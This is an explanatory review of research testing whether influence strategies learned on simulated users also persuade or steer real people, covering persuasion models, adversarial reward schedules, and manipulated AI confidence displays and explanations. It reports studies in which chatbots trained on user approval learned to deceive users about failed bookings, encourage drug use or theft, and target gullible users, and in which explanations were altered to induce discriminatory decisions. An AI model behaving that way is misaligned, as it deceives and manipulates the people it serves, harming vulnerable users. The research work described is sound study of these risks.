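# Testing influence strategies found in simulation on human participants

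## What is being tested when a simulated influence strategy is tried on people?

An influence strategy is a way of choosing messages, recommendations or rewards to get a person to click, buy, agree or believe something. Developers now often let software learn these strategies through practice, much of it on simulated users, which are programs that respond in place of people to what a system says or shows. Researchers may then test a strategy that influenced simulated users on human participants, measuring whether it also influences volunteers, customers or the readers of a feed.

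Training improves a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its next message, item or reward based on what has happened so far. After each exchange, the training program computes a score, which engineers also call the reward, and adjusts the policy so that choices followed by high scores become more frequent. This method, called reinforcement learning, needs far more conversations than researchers could arrange with people. A simulated user contains a user model, which predicts the user's responses. Some user models are statistical models fitted to records of human behaviour. Others are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, with a prompt that describes whom to play.

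Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade a larger one, which played people with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threatened identity or a dislike of pressure. Across 120 test scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance in 52.5%, against 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model in the comparison. When two other language models played the listener on half of the scenarios, acceptance was 75% with one and 45% with the other. The study leaves open whether the trained model would persuade people. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a method for training simulators, also leaves open whether its policies would work on people. It tested them on a panel of nine simulated users and warns that simulators from different model families may share the same biases. Success against several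 simulators is therefore weaker evidence of success with people than it seems.

### Human weakness or simulator artifact

Training strengthens any behavior that raises the score, regardless of why it does. A policy that influences its simulated user may have found something true of people, such as that they agree more readily after being asked about their worries, or it may have found a simulator artifact, a response that real people do not share. The training record looks the same in both cases.

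Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, measured one such artifact in 2,790 sales conversations between a chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the start of each real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and used the same classifier to label that message and the customer's real one. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. A policy trained on these simulated customers would learn that pressure does little harm. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut the average error five-fold, but mostly moved the error to customers who did buy.

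Simulated users can also be harder to persuade than people, so a strategy that fails in simulation may still work on people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human targets with a "rational bot", whose choice follows from the information it receives and the values it starts with. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of human targets, and human persuaders persuaded 45%. In both cases, the same messages would have persuaded the bot far less often.

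### The running example: chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a concrete example of learned manipulation. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. These users discussed personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on a risky choice or raised political questions. A language model read each conversation from the user's side and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Training made replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely, and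 the cycle then repeated with the updated chatbot.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to keep taking drugs or stealing. It told users that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error they could not see. It also left out the dangers of actions that users were considering.

Williams and Carroll then made only a minority of the simulated users in the personal-problems setting "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background notes and to encourage harm only in conversations with them. Those notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both types, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, yet the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster.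 When the opening text contained no cue, the chatbot had to tell users apart by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest.

All of these users were simulated, and the experimenters chose the 2% figure, so it does not estimate how many people are vulnerable. Williams and colleagues call parts of the set-up unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably lead to better ratings. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and the simulation is enough to show that. If some users reward harmful replies and leave a detectable trace, a chatbot can learn in training to identify them. The simulation does not show whether real people would give that feedback or act on what the chatbot told them. The researchers ran no trial with real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems.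 They pointed instead to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback misled human evaluators about factual and coding answers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried the 2024 chatbots on people.

### How researchers put a strategy in front of people

The most direct design is the replay test, in which researchers freeze the trained policy, replace the simulated users with people, and compare the result with a baseline. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a harmless skill. The researchers trained an assistant on simulated users to ask useful questions before it produced an image. They then compared it with the same model without that training, in a preregistered study of 456 sessions with 76 people. With the trained assistant,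 participants matched a reference image more closely and answered fewer questions. A replay test can show that a whole policy works on these people in this task, but it can't show which of the policy's behaviors produced the effect.

What a human trial tests depends largely on its baseline. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also tested trained agents on people, with 36 participants and 239 chats, but it compared two agents that had each trained on a different user simulator. That comparison can show which simulator trains agents better, but not how much either agent gained from training.

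Researchers can instead extract one describable tactic, such as an appeal to fear or a reward given early to build trust. They write messages with and without the tactic and show them to different people. This can show that the tactic itself has an effect, and it lets researchers use a safe topic in place of a dangerous one. The experiment does not test the policy's timing or its choice of target, and the choice of target was most of the danger in the Williams and Carroll case.

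A small pilot can catch gross failures before anyone pays for a large trial. *DiPS* (2026) studied systems that urge residents to evacuate. Each participant chose a resident to play and talked to three versions of the system in random order. The overall acceptance rate resembled the one from simulation, but the ranking of the versions reversed for several characters. Role-play also has a weakness that Chen criticizes in most tests of simulators. The experimenter gives participants a goal, so they never have to decide whether they want it. A pilot can justify a larger study, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of an effect.

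An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a live service on its actual users. The users make real choices, and there are often very many of them, so the test can establish how a new policy changes behaviour on that service. It doesn't measure what users believe or want unless the operator also surveys them. Researchers can also avoid exposing anyone to the new policy by estimating from logs how it would have performed. This method, called off-policy evaluation, works only where the older system sometimes took the actions that the new policy favours.

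### Random assignment, control conditions and confidence intervals

People who seek out a persuasive chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who avoid it, so comparing the two groups would mix the chatbot's effect with differences between the people. Random assignment lets chance decide who talks to the chatbot, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, a computer randomly assigned them to talk with an AI or a human persuader, and they then rated their agreement again.

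Simulated experiments copy this design, but the people in their conditions may not stay comparable. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a language model fills in the unstated parts of a person from the conversation so far. For example, a model told to play a "30-year-old man" may play a serious athlete if a fitness coach talks in technical terms and someone less active if the coach talks in generalities. The two conditions then contain different people. Lin and colleagues tested for this by asking the simulated users about traits that a conversation cannot alter, such as race, and found that for most models the answers differed between conditions. The effect measured in simulation may therefore be wrong even for the simulated population.

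A control condition is what the comparison group receives. Participants' answers can change just because they are asked the same question twice or have spent ten minutes in a chat. To account for this, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had control participants rate one claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats, so that nobody tried to persuade them about the claim they rated. If the control group instead talks to the untrained version of a policy, the difference between groups measures what the training added.

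Any result from a sample also depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the 52.5% acceptance rate that Liu and colleagues obtained in 120 scenarios is about 44% to 61%. It accounts for chance variation among scenarios with one particular simulated listener. Thousands more simulated conversations would narrow it but would not improve the estimate of the effect on people. Measuring that effect requires human participants, and the number needed depends on how small an effect the test has to detect.

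### The retained effect

Transfer is the degree to which an effect found on simulated users also appears in people. A convenient measure of it is the retained effect:

retained effect = effect on people ÷ effect on simulated users

Each effect is a difference from a baseline measured in the same group. Suppose a trained policy raises simulated users' agreement by 30 points and an untrained one raises it by 10, an effect of 20 points. Among people, the trained policy raises agreement by 8 points and the untrained one by 3, an effect of 5 points. The retained effect is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A value of 1 means the whole effect carried over, a value above 1 means the effect was larger among people than in simulation, and a negative value means the strategy backfired among people.

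The ratio is uncertain because the human and simulated effects are both uncertain. If the confidence interval for the human effect ran from 1 to 9 points, the retained effect could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45, even if the simulated effect were known to be exactly 20 points. The ratio also depends on which model the policy is compared with. Liu and colleagues' policy beat the best off-the-shelf model by 26.7 percentage points, but it beat a version trained without their turn-by-turn reward by only 16.7. A human trial would therefore need to use the same comparison model as the simulation for the ratio to be meaningful.

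Averages can also hide the effects of targeted strategies. If a policy shifts 2% of people by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is one point. Most studies would miss or dismiss a shift that small, even though the effect on those 2% is very large.

### What the studies measure

This research measures four outcomes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The easiest to count is a click or choice, such as a purchase, a thumbs-up, or an agreement to evacuate. It records what someone did at that moment, but not whether they acted from conviction, curiosity, or fatigue.

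A stated belief is what a person reports when asked, usually on a scale. The timing of the question matters a good deal. Moore and colleagues asked after every message and found that about half of their participants barely changed their stated beliefs, while the others changed theirs early and then partly reverted.

A lasting preference is one that a person still holds after they stop using the system. Measuring it takes a follow-up days or weeks later, preferably outside the setting where the influence took place. Williams and Carroll called their finding "feedback gaming" because their chatbots exploited flaws in how simulated users gave approval, and they kept the word "tampering" for deeper changes to what users value. Their result is therefore mainly about approval, even within the simulation.

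Harm means that the person ends up worse off, and judging it requires some standard besides the person's approval. A change in belief is not always harmful, since it may correct a mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer the closest evidence from real users on the assumptions behind the 2024 simulations. They used automated classifiers to flag conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and then looked at user ratings in a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. The data are observational, and people who rate a chatbot may not be typical. They make it more plausible that some people reward replies that are bad for them, but they don't show that a trained policy would target those people. Ratings were also above average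 when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when it suggested that a user had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret.

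## Do policies that steer a model of human choice also steer people?

Short decision games allow an unusually complete test of whether a policy that steers simulated players also steers people. Hundreds of people can play the same game online, which gives researchers enough data to fit a user model. They can then train a policy on that model and test it on new players in the same game. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this with three games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In the one game that allows a direct comparison, the policy steered people about three quarters as far as it had steered the simulated players.

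### Training an adversary on recorded choices

Dezfouli and colleagues began by fitting a user model to people who had played without anyone trying to influence them. The model is a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a short list of numbers, its internal state. On each trial the network takes in the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It updates its state and outputs a probability for each action the player could take next. Fitting the network means minimising

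L = − Σ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action that a person then took, and the sum runs over every trial of every player. The better the network predicts what people did, the smaller L becomes. The networks were tiny: Dezfouli and colleagues settled on ten units for one game, eight for another and three for the third, after checking which sizes best predicted players whose data they had held back.

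They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program against it. This program, which they call the adversary, is the policy under test. It controls the game's rewards or what the game shows, and it scores points when the simulated player does what the researchers chose as the target. Because an early reward can affect choices much later, training maximises the total score over a whole game. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps.

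Finally, the adversary played against new volunteers. In two of the games, the user model no longer made choices, but it still updated its internal state from each person's actions, and the adversary used that state to decide what to do next. A poor user model can therefore cause the adversary to learn the wrong strategy in training and then to act on an inaccurate representation of the person it is playing against.

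### Steering a choice between two squares

The first game was a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Each player chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It tried to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the game, so it could not simply withhold rewards from the other one.

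The user model came from 484 earlier players, and 157 new people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, met the adversary. The simulated players chose the target on 76.4% of trials and the people on 70%. Against a baseline of 50%, the retained effect is

(70 − 50) ÷ (76.4 − 50) = 20 ÷ 26.4 ≈ 0.76

The baseline is what equal rewards would naively imply, not the behaviour of a control group. The ratio is also subject to sampling error. In a later competition built on the same game, one algorithm's results imply a standard deviation between players of about 17 percentage points. If these 157 people varied as much, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about 67% to 73%, which puts the retained effect between 0.66 and 0.86.

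In simulated games, the adversary began by putting rewards behind the target square several times in a row. Once the player was choosing that square regularly, the adversary placed rewards behind the other square, where the player was unlikely to look. It also began rewarding the target choice only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much weakening the habit. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target choice more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward behind that square just after they had left it.

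The players could end up at 70% without any unusual weakness. Most of the rewards behind the other square were available when they weren't choosing it, so from what they had seen, the target probably was the better bet. The result is strong evidence about choices, but it doesn't show that anyone came to like the left square more than the right one.

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the procedure on artificial players, which helps explain why a quarter of the effect was lost with people. These players followed Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The researchers fitted a network to 1,000 of these players and trained an adversary on the network. The adversary reached 73.8% against the network and 73.4% against the Q-learning formula, a retained effect of 0.98. So almost none of the effect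 is lost when the fitted model is accurate and the population stays the same. People are harder to model than a formula, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who faced the adversary may also have differed from those who supplied the data.

### Inducing errors and building trust

In the go/no-go task, players saw 350 pictures and had to press the space bar for common ones, such as an orange circle, but not for rare ones, such as a blue triangle, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary controlled only when the rare pictures appeared, and it received no information about the person playing. It was trained on a model of 770 players and then tested on 139 new players. They made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the rare pictures came in random order.

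The adversary shifted the rare pictures towards the end of the game, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. It did not bunch them all together, which would probably have made players more alert. Dezfouli and colleagues call the effect modest but notable for such a simple task. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because they collected the random-order data before the adversary's data. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, which would have removed any players the adversary affected most. They report errors for people but not for the simulated players, so the retained effect can't be calculated for this game.

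In the third game, a trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns any share of the tripled amount. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, choosing each round to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. To fit the user model, the researchers first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment.

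Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on this model, MAX to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and FAIR to make both sides' final earnings as equal as possible. MAX played 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR did. FAIR played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random trustee or MAX did. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

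MAX repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sometimes sent back as much as 75% to draw out a larger sum. FAIR also started generously, but to equalize earnings rather than exploit the investor. An investor who sends 10 units keeps 10, the trustee receives 30, and a repayment of one third leaves each with 20. An investor who sends 4 keeps 16, and the trustee has only 12 even after repaying nothing. Earnings in a round can't be equal unless the investor sends at least 5, so FAIR had to build trust before it could split the earnings evenly.

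### When the user model is wrong

To test how much this depended on having the right user model, Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the opponents in the bandit task. The adversary trained on the model of people reached 55.2% against the model of Q-learning, and the one trained on Q-learning reached 58.1% against the model of people. Measured from the 50% baseline, the adversaries kept about a fifth and a third, respectively, of their advantage against the models they were trained on.

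Both figures come from models. Nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on volunteers, so 58.1% is a prediction of what people would do. The prediction is fairly credible because the same model predicted 76.4% for the other adversary, and the result with people was within seven points of that. But any errors in the model could make it wrong.

A user model fitted on the right population can still fail through covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations it was fitted on and those a new policy creates. The network was fitted only on games in which nobody was trying to manipulate the player. An adversary searches for the sequence of events that most changes the network's choices, and may find sequences that no one in the data encountered. The network has to extrapolate for those sequences, and any error in the adversary's favour becomes a simulator artifact.

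Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. If it still occurs, they suggest running the policy on people, adding the new games to the data, refitting the user model and training again. They conjecture that this loop will often settle on a policy that works, but they did not try it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) used a similar loop. The researchers trained networks to imitate people in a game about sharing public funds, then used reinforcement learning to design a sharing rule that would win these virtual players' votes. They tested the rule against rival rules in elections with new groups of people, and used the data from those games to improve the virtual players before the next round. Each round adds human responses to the kind of situation that the policy creates, where the original data are sparsest.

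### The Choice Engineering Competition

Swapping user models in simulation shows that the choice of model should matter, and an international competition tested whether it does with people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules for the same bandit task, in which each player made 100 choices and each option carried 25 rewards. Entrants could use a quantitative model of choice, which the organisers call choice engineering, or psychological principles, known as choice architecture. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that reacted to each player's choices.

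There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ permissible static schedules, far too many to try on people, but a designer can use a model to search among them. Dan and Loewenstein tested this approach on simulated players that followed Q-learning. A simple schedule that placed the target's rewards first and the other option's last drew 55% of choices to the target. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning drew 64%, and a dynamic one 70%. Schedules optimised for a different model, CATIE, did worse than the simple schedule on the same players, with the static one drawing 53% and the dynamic one 52%.

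The organisers then ran the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, giving more participants to the schedules that were doing best. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, and it significantly outperformed the schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. This is some human evidence for the lesson of the swapped adversaries, because Q-learning is among the most widely used models of how people learn from reward, yet strategies optimised for it lost to strategies optimised for a model that describes people in more detail.

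*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), a rival entry built on the hunch that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. The program first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player had committed to the target again. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, or near the end of the game.

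RaCaS drew 69.8% of choices to the target across 262 people. Its two versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and each significantly beat every other entry in either track. The gaps that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the static winner scored roughly 65%. The two teams' claims are compatible if CATIE's first place was in the static track, where RaCaS did not compete. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of its designers reports that the team's best static schedule, built on intuitions such as making a good first impression, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner.

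RaCaS had an advantage over any static schedule because it could respond to the player, so its lead over CATIE does not show that psychological insight beats quantitative modelling. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is a closer comparison because it also reacted to each player, worked under the same reward limits and was tested on people from the same marketplace. It reached 70%, practically the same score as RaCaS, though nobody has run the two side by side. Training the adversary on a model of 484 people produced a strategy that worked on people, but not one noticeably stronger than RaCaS, which two doctoral students wrote after watching their colleagues click through trial versions.

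It is less clear why RaCaS worked. Its designers attribute its success to people's attraction to regular patterns, but they acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effects of a sense of control or ordinary reward learning. Like the trained adversary, the program hid the other option's rewards, so players had seen more evidence in the target's favour. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average and the rest earned 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Those who were drawn in by the pattern therefore tended to end up slightly worse off in the game.

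### Optimised advice and explanations

The bandit task is artificial by design. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used the same method on a more familiar situation, in which a person makes a decision with help from an AI system. They asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants placed a pointer on a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. A marker then showed the AI's answer and confidence, and participants could move their pointer. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, so its advice was more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

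From 246 people the researchers fitted a user model with two parts. One network predicted whether a person would move the pointer at all, which people did about half the time, and the other predicted how far. They then looked for the way of displaying confidence that gave the simulated people the best final answers, using the formula

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

where |A| is the strength of the original advice on a log-odds scale. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence as it was. Raising β lifts the minimum, so that with α at 1 or any other permitted value a β of 1 keeps every displayed confidence at 73% or more. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The best setting made the advice look considerably surer than it was.

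In simulation, with advice that was right 79% of the time, the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and the share of adjusted answers by 9.1. Vodrahalli and colleagues then randomly assigned new US participants, 50 for each of four tasks, to the original or the exaggerated display. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks, but the share of adjusted answers rose by only 3.3 points, about 0.36 times the simulated rise. With UK participants, 50 for each of two tasks, that share rose by 14.3 points and accuracy by 5.2. Advice on those two tasks was right about 89% of the time. The closest simulated case, with advice that was right 85% of the time, had predicted rises of 11.1 and 3.1 points, so the actual rises were about 1.3 and 1.7 times the predicted ones.

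With about 25 people per group in each task, ratios like these will vary a lot by chance. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect well, but was much less accurate about its size. The improvement in people's accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined data from the two countries. Vodrahalli and colleagues also say that their display can mislead users even though it helps them on average, and they advise against using it in practice.

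Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed the explanations shown with an AI's predictions but not the predictions themselves. Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw the AI's prediction and an explanation that scored how much each fact about the case had counted. Li and Yin fitted a network to the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, and it predicted decisions not used to fit it with 65% to 79% accuracy. For each case, they then adjusted the scores in small steps until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual prediction, so that the explanation looked consistent with it.

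In the harmful version, the researchers tried to make people's decisions discriminatory. They aimed for "high income" for men and "low income" for women, and for "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white defendants. They showed the altered explanations to 310 new people and compared their decisions with those of people who saw standard explanations from SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and in false negatives. The altered explanations significantly widened one of these gaps in three of the four tasks. Two measures across four tasks gave eight chances to find a difference, but three results at the 5% level are still many more than luck would usually produce.

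Li and Yin also used the same user model to steer people towards the answer favoured by a combination of AI and independent human judgement, and accuracy rose in three of four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic comments, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The evidence for this helpful use is somewhat weaker because the researchers recruited the group that saw the helpful explanations in a later round. Participants in both versions rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation, but the survey asked for ratings, not whether anything seemed wrong.

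A policy can also do harm by making people distrust good advice. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) had 225 people identify birds with help from an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers subtly altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the AI named the wrong species. For some participants they chose these pictures at random. For others they chose pictures that people were likely to be sure about, according to a model fitted to data from 179 earlier volunteers. Over the next ten, unaltered pictures, the second group agreed with the AI less often than the first. The AI was right on all ten, so each disagreement was a mistake. The effect was small, as the timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

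Lu and colleagues then built a true policy, which estimates a person's current trust in the AI and decides on each picture whether an attack is worthwhile. It outperformed simpler strategies, but only on synthetic data. In the main evaluation, the simulated decision makers followed the same kind of trust model that the policy used to estimate their trust, which is close to the best case for the policy. Experiments with people have tested the principle that attacks on confident judgements do more harm, but not the policy that exploits it.

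### Why these strategies transferred

The most obvious explanation is that the tasks were narrow. A player in the bandit task chooses between two squares, so the user model has to get only one probability right on each trial. The adversary can only reward either square, both or neither. Over 100 trials this allows a vast number of games, but most consist of short runs of wins and losses that ordinary players have seen many times. The reward limits also kept the adversary close to such games.

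The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by widening a task step by step and measuring the retained effect at each step. Li and Yin's work suggests that limits on how people can respond may matter more than limits on what the policy can do. Their explanations could take any combination of numerical scores, a much larger space than four possible rewards, and their user models were often wrong. The strategies still influenced people in most tasks, where people could only choose between two answers.

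Some strategies have also worked on groups, where players influence one another. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should be connected. In 13 groups of real players, the final cooperation rate was 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose connections never changed. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to the behaviour of people playing a game in which they could return a shared resource with interest or keep it. A planner trained on those networks then encouraged real players to keep contributing. Both games are more complex than choosing a square, but they have fixed rules and a small set of moves.

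There is better evidence that fitting the user model to people doing the same task helps. The swapped adversaries lost most of their advantage although the game had not changed, and in the competition the schedules built on a richer model of human choice beat those built on Q-learning. How researchers collect the training data also matters. Because the trustee in the training games repaid at random, Dezfouli and colleagues' model was trained on people's responses to generous and stingy repayments at every stage of the game, including combinations that a sensible trustee would avoid. Randomised training data at Spotify serve the same purpose for music recommendation.

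Williams and Carroll trained their chatbots without any of these advantages. They did not correct their simulated users against records of people in the same conversations, and both the chatbot and the simulated user could say almost anything.

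## Do conversational strategies developed on simulated people persuade real people?

Both sides have far more options in a conversation than in a choice between two squares. Researchers have tested few persuasive strategies on people after developing or ranking them on simulated people, and most of these trials are small. In some, a strategy selected in simulation also worked on people, but simulations have both overestimated and underestimated how well a strategy would work. The strongest evidence that a learned strategy persuades people comes from a system that learned from human conversations and was then tested on thousands of new participants.

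### Early systems

Researchers trained persuasive systems on simulated users well before chatbots could write fluent text. Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, built an automated salesperson for cameras. They fitted a simple user model to 34 recorded conversations in which three experienced salespeople tried to sell one particular camera to people playing customers. At each turn, the model predicted what kind of remark the customer would make next, such as a question or an answer, and whether the customer now believed that a camera met the criterion they cared about most.

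The policy chose among 13 kinds of move. Some of them used framing, which here means describing a camera in emotionally charged words. It practised in 10,000 simulated conversations to maximise the score

r = (satisfaction + persuasion + naturalness) ÷ 3

where satisfaction is the customer's predicted contentment, persuasion is whether the customer would choose the target camera, and naturalness is how closely the exchange follows the patterns in the recordings.

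Thirteen people then talked to this policy, a policy trained without framing, one that chose moves at random, and a human who chose the moves. A hidden experimenter interpreted their speech for the system and selected the wording of its replies. The framing policy scored about as well as the human, who was the study's first author and had no formal sales experience. The policy without framing had done fairly well in simulation, but with people it did about as badly as random moves. The simulator overestimated how well the systems would satisfy customers and underestimated how well they would persuade them. The sample is too small to establish the size of either error, and Hiraoka and colleagues suspect that 34 conversations were too few to fit an accurate user model.

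Rosenfeld and Kraus's argumentative agent, SPA, combined a formal model of arguments with machine learning and a method for planning sequences of moves. In two experiments with more than 100 people, it persuaded them significantly more often than a baseline agent did, and no less often than people persuaded each other.

### How DiPS chooses a style

The wildfire study *DiPS* (Dialogue Policy Selection) allows a closer comparison of simulated and human listeners. A fire-service operator phones a resident who may not want to leave. A language model writes the operator's words, and DiPS chooses one of five styles for each reply.

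The styles come from an earlier exercise in which people played the operator and experimenters played five residents by choosing recorded lines. Bob doesn't want to interrupt his work. Lindsay is babysitting two children and worries about moving them without their parents' approval. Ross is a van driver stranded with elderly passengers. Each style is based on what the operators said to one of the residents.

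At every turn, a small language model converts the resident's recent remarks into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The selector then picks the style z with the highest value of

Q(h, z)

where h is the conversation so far and Q estimates the score that the conversation will eventually earn if the operator uses style z now. In training, a conversation scored 1 if the resident agreed to evacuate and 0 otherwise. The operator's prompt then receives sample replies in the chosen style.

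A worked example in the slides for *DiPS* shows the selector handling Mary, a resident who was not in its training and who won't leave without her husband. The selector gave Lindsay's style the highest value, 2.44, followed by Ross's at 2.20, while Bob's received 1.31. These values can rank the styles, but they can't be probabilities of success because they are above 1. Lindsay's style acknowledges the worry and then offers concrete help, so the operator promised to stay on the line and send a unit to find the husband.

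The selector learned from stored dialogues because it could not practise during real wildfires. The researchers used implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values in training for choices that are not in the data. This helps only up to a point, because each training dialogue used the style paired with its resident, so the data do not show how Lindsay would have responded to the style that worked on Bob. To compare five styles for a new resident, the selector has to extrapolate for most of them, and its choice may amount to a guess about which training resident the new one resembles.

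The researchers first used simulated residents when they evaluated the finished system. The study therefore tests whether a simulation ranks persuasive systems as people would, which matters to developers who use simulations to decide what to deploy.

### Did people reverse the ranking?

DiPS was compared with two other methods. The zero-shot version gave the language model basic instructions and no examples, while the retrieval version added examples from a single pool of successful operators' remarks. In simulation, DiPS had the lowest success rate, at 63%, compared with 81% for zero-shot and 78% for retrieval. With human role-players, it had the highest, at 79%, compared with 74% for zero-shot and 68% for retrieval. Its designers attributed the reversal to flaws in the simulated residents.

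These percentages are averages across nine residents, each weighted equally. Participants chose whom to play, and fifteen chose Lindsay while two chose Tom, so each conversation with Tom counted more than seven times as much as one with Lindsay. The results below count every conversation equally and include approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Simulated residents | Interval | Human role-players | Interval |
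|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22 of 27 (81%) | 63–92% | 42 of 54 (78%) | 65–87% |
| Retrieval | 21 of 27 (78%) | 59–89% | 35 of 54 (65%) | 51–76% |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44–78% | 44 of 54 (81%) | 69–90% |

DiPS's lead over zero-shot with people comes down to two conversations. The standard error of a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ conversations is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

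and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. With people, DiPS was 4 points ahead, with an interval from 11 points behind to 19 ahead. In simulation, it was 19 points behind, with an interval from 42 behind to 5 ahead. Neither gap is clearly different from zero.

To judge whether the ranking reversed, we need an interval for the change in the gap between the two versions. The gap moved 22 points in DiPS's favour between simulation and people, with an interval of about −6 to 50, which includes zero. The simulator may have ranked the two versions wrongly, or chance may have produced the whole pattern.

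The human result also depends heavily on the results for Bob. Three people played him, and DiPS persuaded all three while zero-shot persuaded one. Without those three, each version persuaded 41 of 51 people, and the equal-weight average is slightly higher for zero-shot, at 79% against 77%.

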